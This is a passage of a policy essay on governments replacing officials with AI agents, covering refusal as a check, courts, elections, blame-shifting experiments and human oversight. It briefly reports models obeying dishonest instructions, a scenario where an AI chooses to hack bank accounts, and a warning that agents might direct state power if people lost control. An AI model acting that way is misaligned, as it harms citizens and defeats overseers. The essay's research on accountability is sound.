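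On 20 October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was demanding the White House tapes. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. The next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox that evening. The public was outraged, and within days members of Congress were preparing to consider impeachment. The two refusals had shown everyone that Nixon's own senior lawyers thought the order was wrong. If an AI agent had sent Cox's dismissal letter, people would have learned only of the dismissal.

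Human subordinates often go along with things they dislike. In the grants case, the acting chairman disagreed with DOGE about which grants to cancel and still let it use his name. But some evidence suggests that language models are more compliant. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues had participants tell a person or a language model how to report die rolls that determined the participants' pay. The models followed openly dishonest instructions more often than people did. However, lying about die rolls for small sums is very different from carrying out an unlawful government order, and developers have released many newer models since.

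Developers can also build agents to refuse some orders. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) argues that they should, but acknowledges that people disagree about which orders. A government buying an agent may want a version that refuses very few.

American officials may be losing some of their freedom to refuse orders. *Slaughter* concerned the heads of agencies, but the law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that its language was "exceptionally broad" and made no exception for ordinary civil servants, although other precedents protect them. In a separate opinion in the case, Justice Neil Gorsuch cited a 2026 rule that exempts tens of thousands more posts from the usual protections against dismissal. If a president can dismiss anyone who refuses, an employee starts to resemble an AI agent. But the president still has to dismiss people, who can then explain why they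 lost their jobs, whereas the government can change an AI agent's instructions without anyone outside noticing.

### Acting before a court can

Courts can forbid an unlawful programme, but they need time to hear a case, and government work has usually been slow enough to give them some. Twenty caseworkers who each process 50 overpayments a day need ten working days to collect from 10,000 households. If families complain and a judge stops the programme at the end of the fifth day, half the households keep their money. An AI agent could collect from all 10,000 in an afternoon, before anyone had opened a letter. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes the related point that agents act too fast and too often for officials to review each action.

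Governments can already act before courts can stop them, even without AI. In March 2025 a US judge ordered the government to turn round planes taking Venezuelans to El Salvador. Two were already in the air and landed there anyway. DOGE cancelled the humanities grants in three days, and the final judgment came 13 months later. Agents would make such cases more common, because they would also finish large programmes, which now take weeks, before a judge could read the papers.

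This matters most when nobody can undo the result. The agency can refund a deduction, however late, but it can't withdraw a cyberattack. Automation might help when the result can be undone, provided the leader obeys the courts. One court order could stop a single agent everywhere at once, while fifty local offices might take days to comply. The agent's log would also list every household owed a refund.

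### One election and millions of decisions

According to Daily Journal's *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight*, the case for the unitary executive is that an agency under the president's control is under the voters' control too. But voters get one choice every four years, and it has to cover everything the president did.

Suppose agents carry out a president's policies on benefits, immigration and grants. Five voters each support the candidate they agree with on more of the three issues.

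| Voter | Benefits | Immigration | Grants | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opposes | Supports | Supports | President |
| B | Supports | Opposes | Supports | President |
| C | Supports | Supports | Opposes | President |
| D | Opposes | Opposes | Opposes | Challenger |
| E | Opposes | Opposes | Opposes | Challenger |

The president wins by three votes to two, although three of the five voters oppose each policy. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. This case is extreme, but it shows that a president can't cite an election victory as proof that voters approve of what an agent is doing in a particular programme.

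The 400 households are in an even weaker position. They are too few to affect a national election, and most other voters will never hear of them. A president in a second term can't run again, so only the president's party has anything to lose. A critic of *Slaughter* at the Center for Progressive Reform adds that two of the last five presidents first took office after losing the popular vote. The critic calls it "magical thinking" to believe that the president is accountable to the people.

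These problems are just as serious when humans run the programmes, but the public has never had to rely on elections alone to hold government to account. Between elections, caseworkers could refuse, officials could testify and courts could intervene in time. Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Slaughter*, but wrote that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing". He worried that presidents would gain the power to make rules and judge disputes as well as enforce the law. Sotomayor, who dissented, said that neither she nor the majority knew whether the ruling would make government more accountable.

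### Leaders who face no competitive election

Hamilton acknowledged that his argument works only if the public can remove or punish the leader. The British king held office for life and was legally unaccountable, so Hamilton thought it wise to give him a council whose members answered to the nation for their advice. Without one, nobody in the executive would have been responsible. But he argued that a council would make an American president less responsible, because people could already hold the president to account.

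By this reasoning, replacing subordinates with agents is worst where voters can't remove the leader. People there may be able to demand the dismissal of a minister who gives a cruel order, but if an agent carries out the ruler's order directly, there is no one they can hope to see removed. The United Arab Emirates, which has the most ambitious programme of this kind, does not choose its prime minister through a competitive election.

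Refusal also matters more in these countries, because it may be the only check. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power and wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Rozenshtein says that one could make a version of his argument about China, Russia or North Korea, because every ruler depends on subordinates who may not do what the ruler wants. That dependence gives an autocrat a reason to buy AI agents to replace them.

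*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that enforcement by AI could give unprecedented legal power to whoever controls the agents. It adds that the agents might direct that power themselves if people lost control of them. A ruler who lost control in this way would have no subordinates to blame.

### When officials block lawful policy

Goldsmith's main challenge to Rozenshtein was that voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy. Presidents since Thomas Jefferson have tried to make officials carry out their policies. Goldsmith asked why it would be dictatorial for an agent that obeyed the law to do what an elected president wanted. O'Keefe and colleagues, who worry about obedient agents, also see significant benefits in having agents help a president carry out a policy agenda.

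Officials sometimes obstruct policies that are plainly lawful. In 2015, Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences after the Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry, and a judge jailed her for five days. An AI agent would have issued the licences without delay. People who value refusal when they dislike a policy have to accept that officials like Davis can refuse too.

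Rozenshtein answered first that Goldsmith's condition is hard to meet, because nobody yet knows how to make sure that an agent obeys the law. Second, he described a different view of democracy, in which the public's wishes emerge from a balance between the president, Congress and the civil service. On that view, winning one election does not entitle a president to have every official or agent share his opinions. Rozenshtein admitted that the disagreement at this point is about democratic theory rather than AI.

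The law might distinguish between kinds of presidential control. *Presidential Administration After Arthrex* (Rosenblum and Hills 2026) separates cases where a president may direct the bureaucracy to achieve policy goals from cases where the law may limit the president to supervising it. A president could then decide how hard the benefits agency should pursue overpayments, but not which households to pursue. An AI agent could follow such a rule, but people would need access to its instructions to check that it did.

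How officials resist also matters. Davis and Richardson both refused openly, so a judge could rule that Davis was wrong and Congress could ask whether Richardson was right. An official who quietly loses a file or lets a deadline pass gives nobody the chance to judge the policy or the obstruction, and gives the leader an excuse. Agents that simply obey would end both kinds of resistance. Losing the quiet kind would probably make leaders more answerable, but without open refusals, courts and legislatures would often not know there was anything to ask about.

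## Can a leader take the credit and escape the blame?

A minister can blame officials when a policy fails, but shares the praise with them when it goes well. If AI agents do the work instead, the minister can probably claim more of the credit, because no officials helped. The blame is harder to predict. People might blame the machine, the company that supplied it or even the households, or they might blame the minister for everything, since he is the only public figure left. Researchers have tested parts of this in experiments, with conflicting results, but they have mostly studied agencies or single decisions, not a leader whose agents run a whole policy.

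### Why politicians avoid blame

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist Kent Weaver argued that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than claiming credit, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. If the overpayment programme saves each taxpayer two pounds, few will change their vote, but a household that wrongly loses its rent money may never forgive the government. Weaver's list of tactics for avoiding blame includes passing the buck and finding a scapegoat.

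Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, sorted tactics for avoiding blame into three groups in *The Blame Game* (2011). Presentational strategies are excuses and spin. With agency strategies, politicians decide in advance who will run the things most likely to go wrong, for example by giving them to a regulator or a contractor. With policy strategies, they choose procedures that leave little to anyone's judgement, so officials can say they only followed the rules.

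An AI agent could help with all of these. The minister can call a failure a technical fault, as the US government's lawyers pointed to ChatGPT in the grants case and Boris Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm" for school exam grades in 2020. He can give the riskiest work to a system that a company built. He can also say the agent treated every household alike, though this may not be true of an agent that works out its own steps.

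### Shifting blame and obscuring it

*Blame shifting and blame obfuscation* (Heinkelmann-Wild, Zangl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways that delegation can protect a government from blame. In blame shifting, people criticise a policy but blame someone other than the government. In blame obfuscation, the policy attracts little criticism. Neither depends on motive, so a government that delegates purely to save money may still be protected.

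Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues expected blame to shift when a government delegates to a body it does not control, such as a central bank. They expected obfuscation when it delegates to a private company or a foreign government, because journalists and opposition parties pay less attention to those than to the state's own agencies. To test this, they collected 424 statements from newspapers in Germany, France and Austria and from the *Guardian* about who was responsible for two European Union policies.

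During the euro debt crisis, national governments first used rescue funds they controlled and later relied more on the European Central Bank. The governments' share of the blame fell from 62% to 34%, and the bank's rose from 8% to 43%. The total amount of criticism stayed about the same. At the EU's sea border, governments first used the EU agency Frontex and later supported the Libyan coast guard. The number of critical statements fell from 164 to 59, but the governments' share of them did not change significantly. Both crises were becoming less urgent, which could explain some of the fall in criticism of border policy. But criticism of the bailouts hardly changed as that crisis eased, so falling urgency is probably not the whole explanation.

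A government's AI agent is harder to blame than a central bank. People can plausibly blame the bank because it has a president, a legal mandate and a right to defy ministers. An agent that follows a minister's instructions has none of these. If his ministry built the agent, the theory predicts that delegating to it will do very little to protect him from blame. Buying the agent from a company should protect him more, because part of the work then moves outside the state. He could also try to convince people that nobody controls an agent once it is running, which is roughly the philosophers' argument for a responsibility gap.

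End-to-end execution may be more likely to obscure a mistake than to shift the blame for it. Each of the 400 households sees only its own wrong demand. The opposition can't attack the minister over the demands until someone notices that they have the same cause, and in the past that person was often a caseworker or a reviewer. If the agent also handles the complaints, the minister may escape criticism without shifting it to anyone.

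### When launching a programme pays

A calculation with invented numbers shows how credit and blame could affect a leader's willingness to take risks. Suppose a programme succeeds with probability p. A leader who gets all the credit for success gains V = 100 points of popularity, and a leader who gets all the blame for failure loses L = 200 points. L is larger than V to reflect Weaver's argument about losses. In practice, the leader gets only a share c of the credit and a share b of the blame.

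The leader's expected gain is pcV − (1 − p)bL. Launching the programme therefore pays when

p > bL / (cV + bL)

| Who carries out the programme | c | b | Gain from success | Loss from failure | Launching pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 0.6 | 0.5 | 60 | 100 | 62.5% |
| Agents, and blame drifts to the machine | 0.9 | 0.3 | 90 | 60 | 40% |
| Agents, and nobody else absorbs the blame | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 | 180 | 66.7% |

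In one example, a leader with human staff expects to lose 20 points by launching a programme with an even chance of success, so he doesn't launch it. With agents, he expects to gain 15 points if the blame shifts to them and to lose 45 if it stays with him. Agents could therefore make this leader either much more reckless or slightly more careful.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of b to c. With c at 0.9, agents make the leader bolder than human staff do whenever b is below 0.75. He can therefore get much more of the blame than before and still be more willing to gamble, because his share of the credit has also grown.

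Obfuscation has a similar effect to shifting blame. Suppose nobody else takes the blame, but the public finds out about only half of failures. The leader's expected share of the blame falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the threshold falls from 66.7% to 50%.

The calculation ignores that agents might change the chance of success, and that a decent leader cares about the households as well as his popularity. For a ruler who faces no competitive election, L may be small whatever the value of b. But the calculation does show which facts to look for. A leader gains most from agents if people credit him with the agents' successes and blame something else for their failures.

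### Do people excuse a government when its AI makes a mistake?

Using an algorithm apparently does not let leaders in the Netherlands escape blame. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered survey experiment with 2,483 people there. Participants held public organisations to the same standard whether an algorithm or a human had discriminated. But they assigned more responsibility to an organisation that had developed the algorithm itself than to one that had obtained it from outside. This fits the theory that outside suppliers offer some protection, and it gives ministers a reason, though a poor one, to buy an agent rather than build one.

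Dutch people may be unusually alert to the problem. Their government resigned in January 2021 after the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm.

An experiment in China had the opposite result. For *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) asked 1,098 citizens about administrative errors. Participants blamed the authorities less when AI made the error or helped make it than when a human made it alone. They also blamed the authorities more when they were told how deserving the victims were. A government could exploit this by keeping attention on the technology and saying as little as possible about the families who lost money.

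In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) found that American participants did not excuse a judge for taking an algorithm's advice. In the study's scenario, a judge gives a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison, and the driver then kills a pedestrian. In different versions, the judge decides alone or gets advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Legal scholars had predicted that following an algorithm would reduce the blame on a judge and that ignoring it would increase it.

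About 2,800 people took part in the first experiment. They blamed the judge more, by about 9% of the scale, for following the algorithm's bad advice than for making the same mistake alone. They also blamed him about 6% more if he had rejected its advice to send the driver to prison. The source of the advice made no significant difference. Both increases in blame were small, did not affect people's willingness to vote for the judge, and did not recur in a second experiment with new participants.

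Participants blamed the algorithm too, but this did not reduce the blame on the judge. Blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between a machine and the person who relied on it. There was some evidence that participants blamed the judge more if they thought he had let the algorithm replace his own judgement. A minister who hands 10,000 decisions to agents has given up far more of his judgement than this judge did. People could reply that ministers never decide individual cases, so he has not neglected a task that was his.

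### Vague goals and precise orders

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports a series of experiments on something closer to an AI agent. British and American participants read about a person who uses an AI system to make money, which the system does by hacking into bank accounts. They then rated how much the person and the system were each to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

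When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, participants gave the user an average rating of 87 and the AI 47. When the user only asked it to make money and the AI chose hacking by itself, the user's rating fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. The ratings changed very little in a third version, where the AI chose the goal as well as the method.

This suggests that the wording of the minister's instructions could matter a lot. If he tells the agent to take money from households without writing to them first, people will probably hold him responsible. If he tells it to recover debts "at reasonable cost" and it decides to skip the letters, people may blame the agent, although he could easily have told it to send them. A leader who expects trouble therefore has a reason to keep his instructions vague.

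The comparison with human subordinates also depends on the instructions. Carro and Lagnado cite earlier research in which participants generally saw a person who followed an instruction to do something harmful as the main cause of the harm. When an AI system carried out an explicit order, participants saw the person who gave the order as the main cause, perhaps because they thought the AI had less freedom to refuse. Replacing officials with AI agents may therefore expose a leader who gives a plainly wrongful order to more blame, but protect one who leaves the method open.

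Adding more contributors reduced the blame on the user further. When the story included a developer who had failed to test the AI for security risks, participants blamed the developer heavily and the user less. In another version, the researchers split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user's rating fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing. Different participants rated the two versions at different times, so the true drop may be smaller. But a government agent built from a foreign company's model, a shared platform and several databases has many more parts that people could blame.

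A minister has a public duty to supervise what his department does, while someone who asks a commercial AI product to make money may reasonably trust its makers. People might therefore blame a minister more than they blamed the user in this story, even for a vague instruction.

### When people think the AI was only following orders

Working with an AI can also increase the blame a person receives. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments about mistakes in a bank's lending team, such as discriminatory loan rejections. The team consisted of either two people or a person and an AI system, and it was unclear which member had caused the mistake. Participants held the person 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI. They did so even when asked to imagine being that person.

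Participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, which appeared to explain the result. About 1,800 people took part, a large number for this kind of research, but Nyilasy and colleagues did not register the studies in advance.

These results seem to contradict those of the hacking experiments, but perceived autonomy could explain both. People blame the AI when a story says it chose the method itself. If they don't know who did what, they tend to assume the AI was doing what its instructions allowed and the human could have stepped in. After a real failure, people would often not know who did what for weeks or months, until somebody published the agent's log.

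This also gives governments some influence over b before anything goes wrong. A minister who has spent two years praising his agents' independence can later say that they acted independently. The UAE's promise of "autonomous execution and decision-making" would support that claim better than the slogan "human leads, AI enables".

The person in the lending team was an ordinary employee, not a manager. If a ministry keeps one reviewer to approve the agent's demands, the extra responsibility may fall on the reviewer instead of the minister. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A fully automated programme has no reviewer in this position.

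### Delegating with real money at stake

Most of this research uses imaginary stories, in which blaming someone has no consequences. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) let people punish and reward each other with real money. At a German university, 149 participants solved logic puzzles. Each then chose whether to let their own answers determine another participant's payment or to delegate the task. Half could delegate to another person and half to an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The participant whose payment was at stake could raise or cut the decider's pay by up to €4.

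After a bad outcome, people who had relied on their own answers received €0.85 on average, while people who had relied on the algorithm received €1.30. Delegating to another person made almost no difference (€0.73 against €0.83). After a good outcome, delegating to the algorithm did not reduce the reward. People who did so received slightly more (€2.70 against €2.38), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

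A leader would want this combination of less punishment for failure and no loss of credit for success, but the evidence for it is weak. The saving was 44 cents, and nobody in the experiment held an office or had a duty to the person affected. Feier and colleagues also tested the effect of delegating in the human group and the machine group separately, and an effect can be statistically significant in one group but not the other even when the two groups don't really differ.

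### Losing the human scapegoat

Officials can protect a politician by being identifiable. *Heuristics and Political Accountability in Complex Governance* (Bertelli and Van Ryzin, 2020) tested this with two US government programmes, small-business loans and agricultural inspections. Bad results made people less willing to vote for a politician, but the effect was smaller if they could identify an administrator responsible for the programme. If an AI agent replaces the administrator, the politician may lose this protection, because a system that cannot resign or be pictured in the newspapers may be an unsatisfying substitute.

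But private companies usually supply the agents, and politicians can shift blame onto them. *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"* (2025) repeated an earlier English experiment with 3,600 people, in a Western setting and in Hong Kong and South Korea. People blamed politicians less for a failed service if a private company had provided it. This effect was typically weaker in the two East Asian societies, and the original study had not found it. Together with the Dutch result on algorithms from outside suppliers, this suggests that a minister's protection may come more from the contract than from the AI, so a ministry could get much the same protection by hiring a company that employs human caseworkers.

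People who blame an AI system may also shift that blame to the victim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, such as a faked kidnapping call or the deletion of a company's files. Each judged two cases and divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Thirty-six percent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case.

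The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault among the other three. If the AI were an employee, the company that deployed it would take on its whole share. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user instead. Removing one party raises everyone else's percentage if their relative shares stay the same, which explains part of this shift. But in 26 of 95 judgements, the victim or the user received more than a proportional increase.

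In a government programme, the ministry both deploys the agent and uses it, so the households are the main outsiders who could be blamed. Someone might say they should have checked their wage records or answered a letter. Nguyen and colleagues studied harms involving private companies, and people may expect more of a government than of a software company. But a minister can encourage people to blame the victims, which the companies in the study's short stories could not do.

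Politicians sometimes blame the public. *When crisis meets election* analysed the German health minister's press conferences during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2021. He both shifted blame and claimed credit, particularly before that year's federal election. He blamed citizens and took credit most often during the "federal emergency brake", when responsibility was more centralised than at other times in the pandemic. This is only one minister in an unusual year, but the pattern is what one might expect when a leader has fewer officials and regional governments to share the blame. A leader whose agents run everything would have even fewer people to share it with.

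### Who gets the credit?

Researchers have studied credit much less than blame, although the worry that leaders will take credit for AI agents' work and escape blame for it depends on both. The most relevant study of public services, *Responsibility attribution, rewards, and sanctions for public service outcomes* by Albrecht, Korac and colleagues (2025), did not involve AI. The researchers told 2,277 people in Germany that satisfaction with a city's street cleaning had risen or fallen, and asked how responsible the mayor and the cleaning department were.

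Participants considered the department highly responsible whether the service had improved or got worse. They considered the mayor less responsible than the department, but more responsible for an improvement than for a decline. Politicians with human staff may therefore already get a larger share of the credit than of the blame, as in the first row of the calculation. Participants were also more willing to punish both the mayor and the department for a decline than to reward them for an improvement, which supports Weaver's view of voters.

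If an agent ran the street cleaning, the department's share of the responsibility would either shift elsewhere or disappear. The mayor might get the credit because nobody else could claim it. Or people might think that the software had done the work and the mayor had only bought it.

A British experiment comes closer to measuring credit for government AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) gave participants descriptions of public services in taxation, welfare and bail decisions, run either by people or with AI. Descriptions that emphasised the AI's efficiency raised participants' trust in government but lowered their sense of control over it. When participants read that officials could not properly assess the AI, could not easily stop relying on it or gave people no good way to challenge it, their trust and sense of control fell sharply.

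Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success", because early gains can hide problems that later damage trust. This could suit an elected leader. The efficiency gains might arrive before the next election, and people might discover the loss of control only under a successor.

Some evidence suggests that people get less credit when they use AI. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* describes research on creative work in which people received less credit if AI had helped them but remained fully responsible for bad results. *What Makes Creation Human* (2026) calls this "losing on both sides". In a 2018 experiment cited in *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), observers rewarded people less for delegating a task to a machine than for delegating it to a person. If the same happened to leaders, using agents would make them much more cautious. With c still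 at 0.6 and b at 0.9, a programme would need a 75% chance of success to be worth launching.

The comparison with writers is not very close, though. Readers praise a novelist partly for the skill and effort of writing, and if the novelist used AI, they can't be sure whose skill they are admiring. Few voters expect a minister to write demand letters himself. Voters reward him for lower taxes or faster payments, which result from his policy whoever does the work.

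The research on creative work also found that people regained some of the lost credit if the AI had learned from their own earlier work. A president could claim credit in the same way for the decisions of a model trained on his speeches. He could say that its popular decisions reflected his thinking and blame the unpopular ones on the model misunderstanding him.

### Why the results differ

The experiments asked people to judge very different things.

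| Study | Who was open to blame | What the AI did | Blame or responsibility, compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and colleagues | A public organisation | Discriminated against someone | No lower than when a human discriminated |
| Tao and colleagues | Government authorities | Made an error or helped to make one | Lower than when a human made the error |
| Ozer and colleagues | A judge | Gave advice | Slightly higher than for deciding alone, or no different |
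| Carro and Lagnado | A private user | Hacked bank accounts | Much lower if the AI chose the method than if the user ordered it |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | A bank employee | Worked in a two-member team | Higher than with a human colleague |
| Feier and colleagues | Someone who delegated a task | Solved puzzles | Slightly lower than for one's own mistake |

The comparisons in the last column matter most. Finding out what happens when a government replaces its staff with agents requires comparing a leader who uses an agent with a leader who uses people. The judge and the puzzle-solvers were mainly compared with someone who had done the work alone, but no minister could handle 10,000 cases alone. The hacking experiments compared different instructions to an AI and did not test one person instructing another.

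The kind of failure may also matter. People who read about discrimination may think of an institution that should have prevented it, while a clerical error sounds more like a software fault. This could explain part of the difference between the Dutch and Chinese results, but so could the two countries' politics. The Chinese participants were judging authorities they cannot vote out, and some may have been reluctant to criticise them.

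None of these numbers should go straight into the calculation as b. Where participants rated each party separately, the ratings can add up to far more than 100, so a rating of 50 does not mean half of the blame. The calculation also requires a measure of the political damage from a failure, and a small change in blame may cause none, as with the judge.

Short stories also leave out the argument that follows a real failure, because the researchers tell participants who gave which instruction and what the AI did. In reality, an opposition party would say the minister ignored warnings, the minister would say the supplier misled him, and the supplier would say the ministry provided bad data. Voters might hear these claims for months before an inquiry established who was right. In the newspaper research, even opposition politicians blamed the European Central Bank instead of their own government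 once the bank had taken on a larger role. An agent has less independence than a central bank, so an opposition party could more easily keep the blame on the minister.

A better experiment would describe a minister whose benefits programme is run by staff, by a contractor or by an AI agent. Some participants would read that the programme had succeeded and others that it had sent out 400 wrong demands. All would then say how much credit or blame the minister deserved and whether they would vote for him. Varying the minister's instructions would show whether setting a vague goal protects an elected leader from blame as well as it protects a private user.

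### What people expect when they delegate

A leader decides whether to launch a programme before anyone has blamed him for it, so his choice depends on how much blame he expects. Some evidence suggests that decision-makers expect algorithms to protect them. In a study of Kentucky bail decisions cited by Ozer and colleagues, the economist Alex Albright found that a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expect part of the blame to fall on the recommendation if the decision turns out badly. If so, the experiment with the drunk driver suggests that they are wrong about how the public assigns blame.

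People also seem to find it easier to hand a moral decision to an AI than to another person. Hüholt and Szech ran two experiments with a total of 5,639 participants. Each participant could either choose between two real donations, one protecting a single child from malaria and the other providing vitamins for seven children, or delegate the choice. In the first experiment, 17% delegated when offered an AI, compared with 6.75% when offered another participant. In the second, which used larger and more representative samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 28% and 18%.

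The second experiment also varied whether the donation was real or hypothetical. When it was real, people delegated more often to the AI (30% against 26%) and less often to another person (16% against 21%). They also rated AI's ability to make moral decisions slightly higher. Hüholt and Szech think people persuade themselves that the AI is competent to justify getting rid of the decision.

People who delegated reported feeling less responsible than those who chose for themselves, and the gap was larger with an AI. But people who feel less responsible may be more willing to delegate in the first place. The reasons participants gave in the first experiment also suggest a motive other than avoiding responsibility. Among those who delegated to the AI, 44% said it would make a better decision and only 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 4% expected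 a better decision and 44% wanted to hand over responsibility. Participants may really have believed the AI would decide better, or they may have found that easier to say than that they were avoiding a hard choice.

Delegating can also make it easier to ask for something dishonest. In the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, about 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others gave a machine a goal by choosing a point on a scale between accuracy and profit, and fewer than one in five were honest. They could ask for more money without telling the machine to lie. A minister who tells an agent to maximise recoveries is in a similar position. Vague instructions make it easier to ask for wrongdoing, and in the hacking experiments they also reduced the blame on the user.

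Not everyone uses machines to avoid blame. In the puzzle experiment, 56% of participants delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, a difference that could be due to chance. They mostly delegated when they doubted their own answers, and seem not to have realised that relying on a machine might spare them some punishment. An experienced politician with advisers and opinion polls would be more likely to notice this.

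A leader could also overestimate how much using an agent protects him from blame. A 2024 study by Dong and Bocian, cited by Hüholt and Szech, found that people hold an AI more responsible for wrongs they committed with it than for wrongs others committed with it. A leader may therefore assign his agents more of the blame than voters do. In the earlier calculation, a leader who expected to get 30% of the blame would launch a programme with an even chance of success, because he thought he would gain 15 points on average. If voters actually gave him 90% of the blame, he should have expected to lose 45 points, but he might not learn this until the agent had taken money from the wrong households.

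## Which arrangements would keep a person answerable?

Scholars and governments have proposed seven main ways to keep somebody answerable when AI agents carry out policy. A government could make people review what agents do, make a senior official sign the agents' instructions, or keep some decisions for humans. It could buy agents that refuse illegal orders, or that report to outsiders automatically. The legislature could require its approval before an agency uses an agent, and the state could pay damages without proof of fault. Nobody has tested most of these on an agent that runs a programme end to end, so the evidence comes mainly from simpler algorithms and from older rules for human officials.

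### What governments have adopted so far

Most governments have chosen human oversight. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to override them and stay aware of their tendency to trust them too much. In April 2025 the White House budget office told US agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

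Only a few rules deal specifically with agents. Australia's guidance accepts oversight by people who watch an agent and step in when needed, and Futian's rules give each system a named guardian. In January 2026 Singapore published a voluntary framework that advises organisations to require human approval at certain points, such as before an agent takes an irreversible action.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for it. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents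 quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should have reason to trust that AI is a force for good.

Burnham was mainly worried about AI systems that improve themselves without human direction, and the guardrails apply mostly to developers. They don't specify which human must keep control of a government's own agents, or to whom that person answers. A minister who starts an agent with one click and could stop it with another has arguably kept control, even though no human decides any household's case. Any British law on AI will also have to wait, because the government wants an international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

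Governments often regulate companies before they regulate themselves. The Prime Minister's Office described a cyber security bill that would make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, but ministers have promised only to review whether the rules should apply to government services.

### A human in the loop

Requiring a person to approve every decision seems the simplest way to put an official back in the process. Australia's guidance includes a weaker "human-on-the-loop" model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a third option, a human "over the loop" who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Someone over the loop can supervise far more cases, but learns late about harm to individuals.

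*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, policies and guidance documents that call for such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions that machines make alone, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. The documents rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and most of the research Green reviewed suggests that it doesn't. People follow wrong advice from computers (automation bias) and also reject good advice. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often overridden algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant, and have done so more harshly with Black defendants. Adding an explanation can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

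Suppose a reviewer checks all 10,000 overpayment demands, catches 60% of the 400 wrong ones and mistakenly cancels 5% of the 9,600 correct ones. That leaves 160 wrong demands and adds 480 wrong cancellations, so the agency now makes 640 mistakes instead of 400. Households are still better off, because the agency bears the loss when a debt is cancelled. But at three minutes a file, the review takes 500 hours, and a minister who bought the agent to save money will soon question whether that time is justified.

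Newer research is somewhat more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had used paid online participants, who had little reason to be careful. When experts did tasks from their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and found automation bias in 9.0% of the public's responses and 3.9% of the cadets'. But the cadets seemed no more willing to accept correct advice, and the experiment could not test whether people notice a problem when the system raises no alert, as a human on the loop must.

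The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to fix an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Some agencies make staff justify any override in writing and get a supervisor's approval, which is likely to discourage corrections. Green thinks it is more promising to have reviewers reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

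Reviewers who can't prevent mistakes may still take the blame for them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact to protect the driver, except that here the nearest operator takes the blame and the system is protected. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. GMU CARE's *Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing for policymakers in Virginia, says the driver was responsible on paper but unable to intervene in practice. This understates her responsibility, because investigators found that she had been watching her phone and could probably have avoided the crash. They also criticised Uber's safety culture, but nobody was prosecuted for it.

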